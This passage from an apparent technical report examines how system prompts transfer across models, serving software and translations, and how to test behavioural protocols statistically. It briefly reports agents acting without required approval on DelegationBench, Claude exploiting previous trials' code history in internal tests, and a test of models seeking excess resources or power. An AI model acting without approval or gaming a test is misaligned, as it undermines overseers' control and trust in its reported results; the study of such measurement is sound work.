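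The experiment and *Control Illusion* tested different kinds of conflict, so their results are less at odds than they first appear. In the experiment, both instruction files reached the model in a user message, not in the system prompt, and no user demanded the opposite of what the new sentence required. The sentence also named the two sources and specified which took priority, whereas a model that receives conflicting system and user messages has to infer the order of priority from its training. A developer could write a similar line for the memory assistant, such as "If the user tells you not to check your memory, check it anyway when the request involves food." The coding experiment doesn't show whether the model would still follow that line if a user insisted otherwise.

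It also did not compare stronger and weaker models, since it used only one model with each agent. In every project, the code was right and the file was wrong. A team that has just adopted a new convention may instead have an up-to-date file and old code that nobody has converted yet. An agent that followed the same sentence in that case would keep writing code in the old style.

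## Does the same prompt work after a change of model or serving software?

A system prompt can go out of date when developers replace the model or the software that runs it. A prompt tuned to one model often does little to improve another's performance and sometimes worsens it. Forceful instructions that older models needed may make newer ones take the requested action too often. Even the same model can follow an instruction in one setup and fail in another, because software processes the model's text before any tool runs.

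### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

The most direct experiments on changing models use optimised prompts. A program produces these without changing the model itself, by testing a prompt on practice questions with one particular model, creating variants and keeping the ones that score best. Some optimisers only select worked examples to include in the prompt. Others, such as GEPA, use a second model to analyse the failures and rewrite the instructions to prevent them.

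Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used GEPA to optimise a system prompt for each of 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. The task was to decide whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They tested each model on 400 questions with the other ten models' prompts. On average, using another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with a plain starting prompt. Moving model A's prompt to model B had a different effect from moving B's to A.

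More answers changed than that small average suggests. The models gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of questions, so about 38 of the 400 answers changed in a typical pairing, with a net loss of no more than about six correct answers. A developer who compared only the two accuracy scores would miss most of these changes. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, changed the most, keeping only 54.0% of its answers when it received the prompt optimised for Llama 4 Maverick.

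Models that usually agree can still respond differently to a change of prompt. Chlenski and colleagues gave all 11 models the same ten alternative system prompts and recorded how each prompt shifted the models' confidence on every question. Under these prompts, GPT-4o's confidence explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4.1's. But the shifts that a new prompt caused in one model explained less than 10% of the variation in the other's shifts. A developer therefore can't assume that a rewording that helped GPT-4o will help GPT-4.1, even though both come from the same company and mostly give the same answers.

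Prompts transferred between models did somewhat better in a study of chess puzzles. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six prompt optimisers on eight models, starting from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. They then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on all the others. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had no improved prompt to transfer. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

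The prompt that transferred best came from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, which picks from a list of legal moves instead of generating text. This prompt improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.49% to 17.59%, which is higher than DeepSeek's average with any optimiser run on it directly. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse.

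Many of these effects are tiny. The smallest of the seven gains from Jev's prompt was 0.18 percentage points, or one extra puzzle out of 559. Some of the 31 improvements may therefore be due to chance, although DeepSeek's gain is too large to dismiss so easily.

The content of the prompts may explain why some transferred badly. The optimisers that helped Flash Lite most can add worked examples, and examples made up about 78% of the text in its most successful prompts. Examples seem to affect models differently. An optimiser that adds only examples cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%, even though it had chosen them for Luna. But Lesort and colleagues did not transfer the examples and the written advice separately, so they can't show which caused the harm.

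Portability also depends on the model that receives the prompt. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a prompt containing worked examples until removing anything more would change the output. On six open models, they deleted an average of 65.3% of the examples' characters. Some models yielded short versions that worked well on other models, while others could use the short versions made for most other models. The researchers checked each deletion on only two test inputs, so the shortened prompts might fail on a wider range of requests.

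### Would a plain instruction transfer better?

These experiments measured correct answers, not whether a model followed a rule about when to act. They may also overstate how hard it is to transfer a plain instruction between models. An optimiser corrects one model's mistakes, and those corrections are of little use to a model that makes different ones. The memory assistant's rule was not fitted to any model's weaknesses, so a change of model should weaken it less.

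A plain instruction can still transfer badly. Sun and colleagues tested an instruction to use tools sparingly, which greatly reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy but hardly affected Qwen3-32B's. Real system prompts are also rarely as plain as they look. A developer who adds a sentence each time the assistant makes a mistake is optimising by hand, and after a year the prompt may fit its model as closely as one produced by GEPA. The optimised memory prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested helped mainly two of five models, so a developer who switches models could lose the benefit of those additions.

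### When old emphasis becomes too strong

Developers often put an instruction in capitals when a model doesn't follow it reliably. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. If a developer wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to stop an older model from missing tool calls, the same line may cause these models to make unnecessary ones. Anthropic recommends "Use this tool when..." instead and advises against lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]".

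The log-odds account of wording shows how the same words could have such different effects. Suppose an emphatic line adds 2 to the log-odds of a call in an older model. The rate of needless calls rises from 2% to 13%, which may be an acceptable trade for fewer missed calls. If a newer model responds twice as strongly, the line adds 4 and the rate rises from the same 2% to 53%.

Those numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the rate of needless calls before or after the rewording. The warning is Anthropic's advice about its own models, presumably based on experience and internal tests. It doesn't show how large the problem is or whether other companies' models have it, but it is consistent with the experiment by Ke and colleagues, in which an emphatic prohibition made a small Qwen model skip calls it needed to make.

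Besides emphasis, other parts of a prompt can become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic advises developers moving to Claude Opus 5 to delete instructions to double-check work, because that model already checks its work and the instructions make it check too much. By contrast, in Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, so developers have to lower the effort setting instead.

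Anthropic tells developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model only, and to test it before using it on another. It also publishes separate guides for its recent models, such as *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. It provides its instruction on children's medicine doses in several wordings and asks developers to copy the one for their model exactly. One version just tells the model not to give a number from memory. Another also forbids typical ranges and amounts calculated from the child's weight. One adds a paragraph about users in emotional distress. Anthropic evidently does not rely on a single wording to make all its models behave alike.

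Newer models may also need fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old prompt included an instruction to write no comments in code by default, because earlier models' comments were often wrong. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code, because the old rule got in the way when a user wanted comments or when complex code needed them. Anthropic moved some of the removed text, the instructions on code review and verification, into skills that the agent opens when it needs them.

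The company found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations but gives no scores. Such tests may not detect a missing rule, just as GPT-4o's success rate fell only a little when Yao and colleagues deleted its retail policy. The Claude Code result is good evidence that newer models can write working code without the old rules, but weak evidence about a rule such as the one on checking memory, which requires something a model would often not do by itself.

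### The same model behind different software

Changing how software requests a tool call can change which models fail. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, compared three methods on seven small open models, all running on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With a guided call, the software names the tool and restricts the model's output to the tool's required format. With automatic choice, the model decides whether to call the tool and writes any call without that restriction. With the two-stage method, the model is prompted to decide first and then make the call.

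The table shows how often the final answer matched the tool's result. Each model answered between 33 and 125 questions, all of which it had already answered correctly from memory.

| Model | Guided (%) | Automatic (%) | Two-stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 | 32.8 | 97.6 |
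| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 29.1 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 88.5 | 25.0 |
| Hermes-3 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |

A developer who tested only guided calls would reject Mistral and keep Llama, while one who tested only automatic choice would do the reverse, so neither test alone is enough to choose between them. Llama-3.1-8B attempted tool calls under automatic choice but often got the format wrong, typically by putting quotation marks around a true-or-false value, so that the software received a word instead. The guided method made that mistake impossible. In three further runs with random sampling, Llama again scored only 27% to 32% under automatic choice. Hermes-3, which another developer trained from the same base model to use tools, made few such errors.

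Mistral's low scores came from a fault in the serving software, not the model. Its high score is also misleading, because under automatic choice it gave the right answer 88.5% of the time but ran the tool in only 38.5% of episodes. It could answer most of the questions from memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.6% with the two-stage method without ever running the tool. An assistant like this would look reliable in a test of general knowledge but miss Priya's allergy, which is recorded only in the user's notes.

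### How serving software changes behaviour

Two companies can host identical model weights and still give the model different input. If a host uses an old or faulty chat template, for example, the developer's words and the tool descriptions reach the model in a format that was rare or absent in its training data. Mistral's fault arose at about this stage. vLLM's usual method of preparing the model's input produced an error on guided calls, and after the software switched to a fallback method, it rejected 302 calls, none of which it could read.

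The host also has to interpret the model's output. Models write tool calls as text, in formats that vary between families, and a component called a parser extracts the tool's name and the values to pass to it. If the parser is built for a different format, the call never runs. The developer's logs may then make it look as if the assistant skipped its memory search, when it actually wrote a call that the parser didn't recognise.

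A change of wording can expose a software fault. Under one phrasing of the instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's guided calls got stuck producing blank space, and 238 of 260 could not be read. With automatic choice, all 260 calls ran on the same questions. A developer who saw only the guided results would probably have blamed the new phrasing or the model.

Numerical precision is a subtler cause. Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers, and some hosts round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and money. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every token, which matters most when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the model gives a 50.5% chance to starting a memory search and 49.5% to answering directly, and the software always picks the more likely option. An error of 0.03 in the log-odds is enough to reverse the choice, and everything after it changes too. If the chance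 of a search were 99%, the same error would not change the choice. A rule that a model only just follows is therefore the most likely to fail on a host that rounds the weights.

Studies often fail to isolate the effect of weight precision. Varlamov and colleagues ran one 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 4-bit weights and found that, after a tool error, it withheld an answer only 49% of the time, compared with 76% to 100% for the smaller models. But the large model was also from a newer generation, so they do not attribute the difference to precision. Results can also vary slightly on an unchanged server. Two of their runs with random sampling switched off differed by three episodes in the questions the model answered correctly.

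### Translating the system prompt

A company entering a new market may translate its system prompt and change nothing else. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested how translation affects adherence to the system prompt of Claude Code. Mason used Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and gave each version to four models. Mason wrote 22 probes, each an English user message designed to test one instruction, and ran every probe three times. The table shows average adherence on a scale from 0 to 1.

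| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

The averages differ only moderately, but single instructions could fail completely. On an instruction not to use the to-do list tool while saving code changes, Haiku scored 1.00 in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, and Gemini's scores were the reverse. Each score comes from three trials with random sampling switched off, which is close to repeating one trial. Gemini's result looks especially shaky because in Mason's later experiment on rewording this instruction, it scored 0.00 in every language and with every wording, apparently including the original.

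Some of the failures came from the translation itself. The English prompt includes an instruction to hand complex analysis to a helper called Explore. In Spanish the name became an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22. The Mandarin translation of another instruction accidentally helped by putting "prefer" in bold, and Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00. No native speakers had checked the translations, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of a language from that of a poor translation.

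Mason proposes a more general cause, that commands carry different social force in different languages and that models have learned this from their training text. To support this, Mason rewrote the to-do list instruction as a list of facts, such as "Disabled: TodoWrite". Haiku's Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00, and the variance between languages, averaged over the four models, fell by 81%. None of the 21 probes for unchanged instructions changed as much, which gives a p-value of 0.045, the lowest possible with 21 comparison probes.

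Haiku accounts for most of that improvement, and the new version was a clear item-by-item list as well as a statement of fact, so the layout alone may have made the difference. Mason also found that deleting instructions from the English prompt always lowered Haiku's overall adherence, while deleting many of the same instructions from the Spanish prompt raised it, possibly because the Spanish commands interfered with one another. Rewriting three of those commands as statements mostly removed that pattern. But this part of the study used only Haiku, and Mason did not test whether the difference between the two languages could be due to chance.

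## How should a protocol be tested across models and deployments?

To test a protocol, a developer sends the assistant messages with and without the trigger and checks the logs to see what it did. The number of different situations matters more than the number of trials, because an assistant that misses a trigger once will often miss it again in the same situation. A good result applies only to the model, prompt and software that produced it.

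The memory assistant's rule can serve as a worked example: "Whenever the user mentions a person you know, check your memory before replying."

### Turning the rule into events

A program can score this rule only after the developer has defined it as events in a log. The trigger is a message that names someone with a page in the test memory. The required action is a memory search that the harness runs before the assistant's first words to the user. A later search counts as a miss, and so does a search call that the harness never runs.

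The developer then has to decide how to score borderline cases such as "my sister". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If they wouldn't agree, the developer should clarify the rule or drop the case. If the user mentions a Marcus who isn't in the memory, the assistant can only find that out by searching, so the search shouldn't count as an error.

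The scoring must also match the instruction as written. Anthropic describes some faulty tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The instructions were to reach a certain score, but only models that exceeded it passed, so models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

Anthropic generally advises developers to grade an agent's result rather than its steps, since agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. A behavioural protocol is an exception because the developer asked for the step itself. The advice still applies to whatever the protocol leaves open, such as the search terms.

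### Scenarios in pairs

Each scenario with the trigger needs a partner that is as similar as possible but lacks it.

| With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|
| Priya is coming to dinner on Friday, what should I cook? | I'm cooking dinner on Friday, what should I make? |
| Jordan is coming to lunch, what should I serve? | I'm going to Jordan in May, what should I eat there? |
| Priya is coming on Friday, how do I spell "hors d'oeuvres"? | How do I spell "hors d'oeuvres"? |

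An assistant that searches whenever food comes up would fail the first pair, and one that reacts to the word "Jordan" would fail the second. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it needed to include both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the prompt and the test over many rounds to balance unnecessary searches against missed ones.

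Where possible, the test memory should contain a fact that changes the right answer, such as Priya's peanut allergy, so that the developer can check whether the assistant used what it found.

### Wordings, runs and a control

If the developer writes ten such pairs, or 20 scenarios, and phrases each user message in five ways, running every version five times on three models takes 3 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 1,500 trials, or 500 per model. Testing every model on a second host would double the total to 3,000. Rabanser and colleagues also used five runs and five paraphrases per task, with the paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

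The wording of the rule should stay fixed during this test. A developer who wants to compare several versions should do so beforehand on other scenarios, because a version chosen using the test scenarios may fit their peculiarities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in ten jurisdictions, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work.

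The trials should use the product's sampling temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, and acknowledge that this may overestimate reliability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

Every trial also needs a fresh conversation and a reset memory. Earlier prompts that stayed in the context distorted Gupta's first results on over-compliance, and Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the code history from previous trials.

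A control condition, with the rule deleted from the system prompt, shows how often each model would search anyway. It uses only the original wording of each message and adds 3 × 20 × 5 = 300 trials.

### Scoring the action and the answer

The developer needs both the log, to see whether the search ran, and the reply, to see whether the menu was safe, because a model can give the right answer without running the tool, as Mistral-7B often did in MemToC. An assistant might break the rule by skipping the search but happen to suggest a safe dish, such as lentil soup, or it might follow the rule, find the allergy and still suggest satay, which is unsafe for the user.

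The results below are invented. The last column comes from the control condition.

| Model | Missed triggers (%) | False triggers (%) | Correct decisions (%) | Searched on trigger without the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 88 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 88 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 94 | 90 |

Models A and B have the same average, but A misses 50 of its 250 triggers and B misses only 10. The average also assumes that half of all messages contain the trigger. If only a quarter do, A would miss 50 searches and make 30 unnecessary ones in 1,000 messages, while B would miss 10 and make 150. B is safer for Priya, though slower and more expensive to run.

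Model C has the best score, but it searched on 90% of triggers without the rule and 94% with it, so its score is mostly evidence of a good default rather than of following the system prompt. Model A is the worst at detecting triggers, but the rule changes its behaviour the most.

The table doesn't show whether a model's failures are concentrated or scattered. A's 50 misses might all come from two scenarios that it fails in all 25 trials, or be spread across all ten. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends also reporting how much results vary between runs of each task, which would distinguish these cases.

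### How many trials does a claim need?

A clean test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in 20:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 30 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

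The 1% claim requires about 300 trials if there are no failures, about 470 if there is one, and about 630 if there are two. The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the bound looks good will sometimes succeed by luck.

In the permission tests on DelegationBench, models acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 cases, or 0.33%. Even if all the cases were independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1%, three times the observed rate.

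### Why repeated runs count for less

Suppose a model searched correctly in all 250 trials with the trigger. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, but the trials are not independent, because they cover only ten scenarios with 25 trials each. If a model nearly always does the same thing within a scenario, the other 24 trials add little information. In the extreme case, the developer has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%.

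Clustered standard errors correct for this. A standard error measures how far an average would typically move if the developer repeated the test with new scenarios. The usual formula assumes that every trial is independent, while the clustered version, which Miller adapts from the social sciences, treats each scenario as a group:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over scenarios of D²)

n is the number of trials, and D is the total deviation for one scenario. The developer calculates D by subtracting the overall average from the result of each trial in that scenario and adding up the differences. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel if trials within a scenario are unrelated, but if the trials agree, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

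If model A failed two scenarios every time and passed the other eight, its average would be 0.2, with misses scored as 1. D would be 25 × 0.8 = 20 for each failed scenario and 25 × −0.2 = −5 for each of the others. The clustered standard error would be √(2 × 400 + 8 × 25) / 250, or about 13 percentage points. The usual formula gives 2.5 points, which would make the 20% miss rate look five times as precise as it is. Even the clustered figure is rough, because there are only ten scenarios.

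Real tests can have errors of this kind too. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the usual one.

Repeating the same scenarios soon adds little. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from ones a model always fails to ones it always passes. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it six times reduces it by five-ninths. Repeats can never reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, but adding questions can keep reducing it.

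A developer who can run 500 trials per model would usually learn more from 100 scenarios in five wordings, each run once, than from 20 scenarios in five wordings, each run five times. Rerunning a small sample of the 100 scenarios would still show how much behaviour varies by chance. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the safest plan is to run 300 different scenarios that contain the trigger, once each.

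The scenarios should also resemble what users write. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which is a way to find large problems with little effort. But such tasks are harder than average, so the failure rate measured on them will probably be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### Comparing two models or settings

When a developer tests two models on the same scenarios, they should compare the results scenario by scenario. Some scenarios are harder than others for both models, and comparing them this way removes much of that shared variation.

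McNemar's test does this for pass-or-fail results. Call a scenario reliable if the model gets every run right. Let b be the number of scenarios that are reliable only with the new model, and c the number that are reliable only with the old one. Scenarios on which the models agree drop out, and the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the new model gains six scenarios and loses one, χ² is 25/7, or 3.6, which falls just short. An exact calculation is better for counts this small and gives a p-value of 0.125. A 20-scenario test can therefore miss a sizeable improvement. With 30 gains and five losses in a larger test, χ² would be 17.9.

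In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) applied this test to agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran the 361 tasks of the OSWorld benchmark three times per setting and counted a task as reliable if all three runs succeeded. They clarified the instructions in one setting, switched off random sampling in another, and in a third changed cosmetic details, such as the wallpaper and cursor size, in two of the three runs.

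| Change | Model | Reliable before (%) | Reliable after (%) | Net change in tasks (b − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | +48 |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | +22 |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | +9 |
| No random sampling | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 16.6 | −20 |
| No random sampling | OpenCUA | 12.5 | 18.0 | +20 |
| No random sampling | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | +19 |
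| Cosmetic changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 55.7 | −20 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except Kimi's gain of nine tasks. A second test, which counts partial gains such as a rise from one success to two, did find a significant improvement for Kimi. Clearer instructions made all three stronger models more reliable, whereas removing randomness helped two and hurt the third. (The published percentages for GPT-5 correspond to a gain of 44 tasks, not the reported 48.)

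The instructions were user requests, not system prompts. One was to add a note to a slide, which could mean a comment or the speaker's notes. GPT-5 wrote the clearer versions after seeing the code that scored each task, so these versions may have helped partly by revealing what the code checked for. A developer can't rewrite users' messages this way, but can remove similar ambiguities from a protocol.

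Three models make three pairs to compare, and separate hosts add more. At the 5% level, three independent comparisons would have a 14% chance of at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts the p-values across all the pairs to account for this.

### When another model does the scoring

The memory search needs no judge, because code can find it in the log. Deciding whether a menu takes account of an allergy is harder, and developers often give that job to another model. A judge's mistakes can swamp a low failure rate, as a formula from Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, makes clear:

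reported failure rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

T is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and F is the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the time, T is 90% and F is 5%. The judge then flags 1.8% of all replies correctly and 4.9% by mistake. The measured failure rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are fine.

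If the developer knew T and F exactly, reversing the formula would recover the 2%. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from a sample of replies that people have labelled. With 100 labelled replies, the uncertainty in F alone would make the corrected rate uncertain by about five points either way. Feng and colleagues therefore add this uncertainty to the threshold a model must meet. The human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that T and F then measure agreement with the annotator instead of accuracy.

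Comparisons are less vulnerable to judge error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. In the formula, F cancels, but the difference is multiplied by T − F, so the judge above would report a ten-point drop as 8.5 points. The argument is also weaker for two unrelated models, because a judge may be more lenient towards one model's style.

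Scoring code can be wrong as well. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults, including one that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic advises developers to read the full records of many trials before trusting a score.

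### Rerunning the test

Anthropic recommends running automated tests whenever the agent changes or the developer upgrades the model. A regression test repeats tasks that the agent already handles, so the agent should pass nearly all of them, and a lower score suggests that something has broken. Kaplan notes that companies update models without renaming them, so developers should also rerun the test on a schedule.

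Before blaming an update for a lower score, the developer needs to know how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan measured this by sampling answers twice from each version of two small open models. The test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether a model would seek more resources or power than it needed. The two scores for the same version typically differed by about three percentage points.

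The smallest change that Kaplan's test could reliably detect depended on the model's baseline, ranging from about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time to 11 points for one that did so 63% of the time. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With only ten trigger scenarios and similar variability, the smallest drop the memory test could reliably detect would be roughly 5 to 19 points, so it could easily miss a rise in missed triggers from 4% to 8%.

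Scores for the same unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between servers, so the old and new versions are best run side by side on the same host. The International Network advises recording the model version, host, code version, prompt template and settings for every run, so the developer can trace a later difference to its cause.

Those settings include whether reasoning is on. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The two gave acceptable answers about equally often with reasoning on, but with it off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice did so 30 points less often. Kaplan measured general tendencies, not obedience to a system prompt, but a developer who switches off reasoning to save money should still rerun the protocol test.

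Public guidance covers only part of this work. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that includes agent systems. The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked NIST to make them a basic requirement. The International Network's guidance recommends running several trials per item and checking judges against people. But it doesn't cover a test of the memory rule, because it excludes both tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

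## What helps when wording alone is not enough?

Developers can check a model's output as it works, move some decisions from the model into code, or train the model to follow instructions better. Code works well for rules whose triggers it can detect, and training helps most in models that start out weak. But a protocol that a model only partly follows can do more harm than no protocol.

### Holding a model to its protocol

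A runtime check is code that inspects a model's output during a task and rejects or corrects it. Liu (2026), in *TRACK, RANK, CRACK*, combined a runtime check with SLEUTH, a system prompt for agents that answer questions in several steps. In one four-hop question, the agent has to name the winner of the IndyCar race in the largest city in the home state of the performer of the album *Mingus Plays Piano*. It has to find the performer (Charles Mingus), the state (Arizona), the city (Phoenix) and the winner (Mario Andretti).

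In a long search, early findings disappear under later results. SLEUTH therefore tells the agent to write out three lists after every tool call:

- confirmed facts, each with its source
- possible answers, ranked by the evidence for them
- open questions, each with a proposed search and a priority

The agent then searches for an answer to the most important open question. It has 20 turns. If it reaches turn 14 without an answer and has recorded at least two facts, the software prompts it to answer from what it has.

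Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed this protocol unaided. It answered 53.1% of 405 four-hop questions correctly, versus 42.0% under ReAct, a common method in which the agent reasons between searches but keeps no lists. GLM-5, given the same prompt, kept the lists on only about 15% of turns. Liu then gave GLM-5 an adapted prompt with clearer markers for each list, and added a runtime check that rejected any reply without the right notation and reminded the model of the format. Adherence rose to about 99%.

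The table shows how often GLM-5 answered correctly. HotpotQA is a separate and easier set of two-hop questions.

| Setup | Turns following the protocol | HotpotQA (%) | Two-hop (%) | Three-hop (%) | Four-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | – | 64.6 | 55.4 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| SLEUTH, original prompt | about 15% | 64.4 | 52.6 | 42.6 | 29.9 |
| SLEUTH, adapted prompt and check | about 99% | 65.6 | 61.5 | 54.3 | 48.9 |

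On four-hop questions, the adapted prompt and the check raised GLM-5's accuracy by 19 points, from 29.9% to 48.9%. But GLM-5 scored 37.8% with plain ReAct, so 7.9 of those points only made up for harm done by the original prompt. That harm was close to zero on HotpotQA and grew with the number of steps.

One possible reason is that the SLEUTH prompt replaces ReAct's instruction to reason about each result with an instruction to keep lists, so a model that doesn't keep them has neither the lists nor the instruction to reason. It may also keep searching because it rarely records the two facts that would trigger the message at turn 14. A developer who moved this prompt from Sonnet to GLM-5 would have lost accuracy, and would have discovered the loss only by also testing GLM-5 without the protocol.

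### Is adherence the active ingredient?

Liu's results support the claim that adherence to the protocol matters a great deal for a model that can do the task. They do not support Liu's stronger conclusion that adherence, not the model's capability, is the "active ingredient".

The adapted prompt alone raised adherence from about 15% to about 90%, and the check added the rest. Most of the improvement in adherence therefore came from better wording. Liu gives accuracy only for the prompt and check combined, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy the check added. The new prompt may also have helped GLM-5 in ways unrelated to keeping the lists.

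Better adherence also made the message at turn 14 more likely to appear, so some of GLM-5's gain may come from being pushed to answer at the right time. That message raised Sonnet's score on four-hop questions by 4.0 points. Liu found that it added only 0.2 points for an agent using ReAct, so it seems to help only an agent that has organised its findings. The check also gave GLM-5 a small advantage because rejected replies didn't count towards the 20 turns, although GLM-5 needed only 1.2 reminders per question on average.

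Sonnet scored higher than GLM-5 even when both models followed the protocol, which suggests that capability still matters. It led by 66.5% to 61.5% on two-hop questions, 63.7% to 54.3% on three-hop and 53.1% to 48.9% on four-hop. The protocol added about 11 points to each model, so Sonnet's four-hop lead was 4.2 points, the same as under ReAct.

Liu also notes that GLM-5 with the enforced protocol beat Sonnet without it, by 48.9% to 42.0%. This is useful for a developer with a limited budget, but the two models were close to begin with. Under ReAct, GLM-5 was slightly ahead on two-hop questions and clearly ahead on HotpotQA. Its main weakness in this study was in following the protocol's instructions.

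Perfect adherence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the check covers only notation, not whether the lists make sense. One question depended on where Samuel Brannan worked during the California gold rush. The agent correctly recorded that he had worked in San Francisco, but the relevant place was Sacramento. SLEUTH doesn't let an agent withdraw a confirmed fact, so the agent kept looking in the wrong place.

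A simpler protocol might be easier for a weak model to follow. With only the list of facts, Sonnet scored 49.9% on four-hop questions, keeping most of the full protocol's improvement over ReAct. But Liu tested this shorter version only on Sonnet, which had no trouble following the full protocol.

### What other remedies require

A format check still leaves every decision to the model. Other remedies give the model more specific help or fewer choices, and each requires something different from the developer.

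| Remedy | What it requires | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Output that code can recognise | Whether the content is right |
| Timely reminders | Control of the harness and a record of past failures | New kinds of failure, tasks the model can't do |
| Writing the start of the reply | Access to the model's hidden states, labelled examples | Triggers unrelated to the model's own ability |
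| Forced tool call | A trigger that code can detect | How well the model uses the result |
| Permission step | Precise rules about tool calls | What the assistant says, unnecessary refusals |
| Rules in code | A policy that breaks down into factual questions | Mistakes in answering those questions |
| Further training | Access to the model's weights and suitable data | Failures unlike those in the training data |

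### Reminders at the right moment

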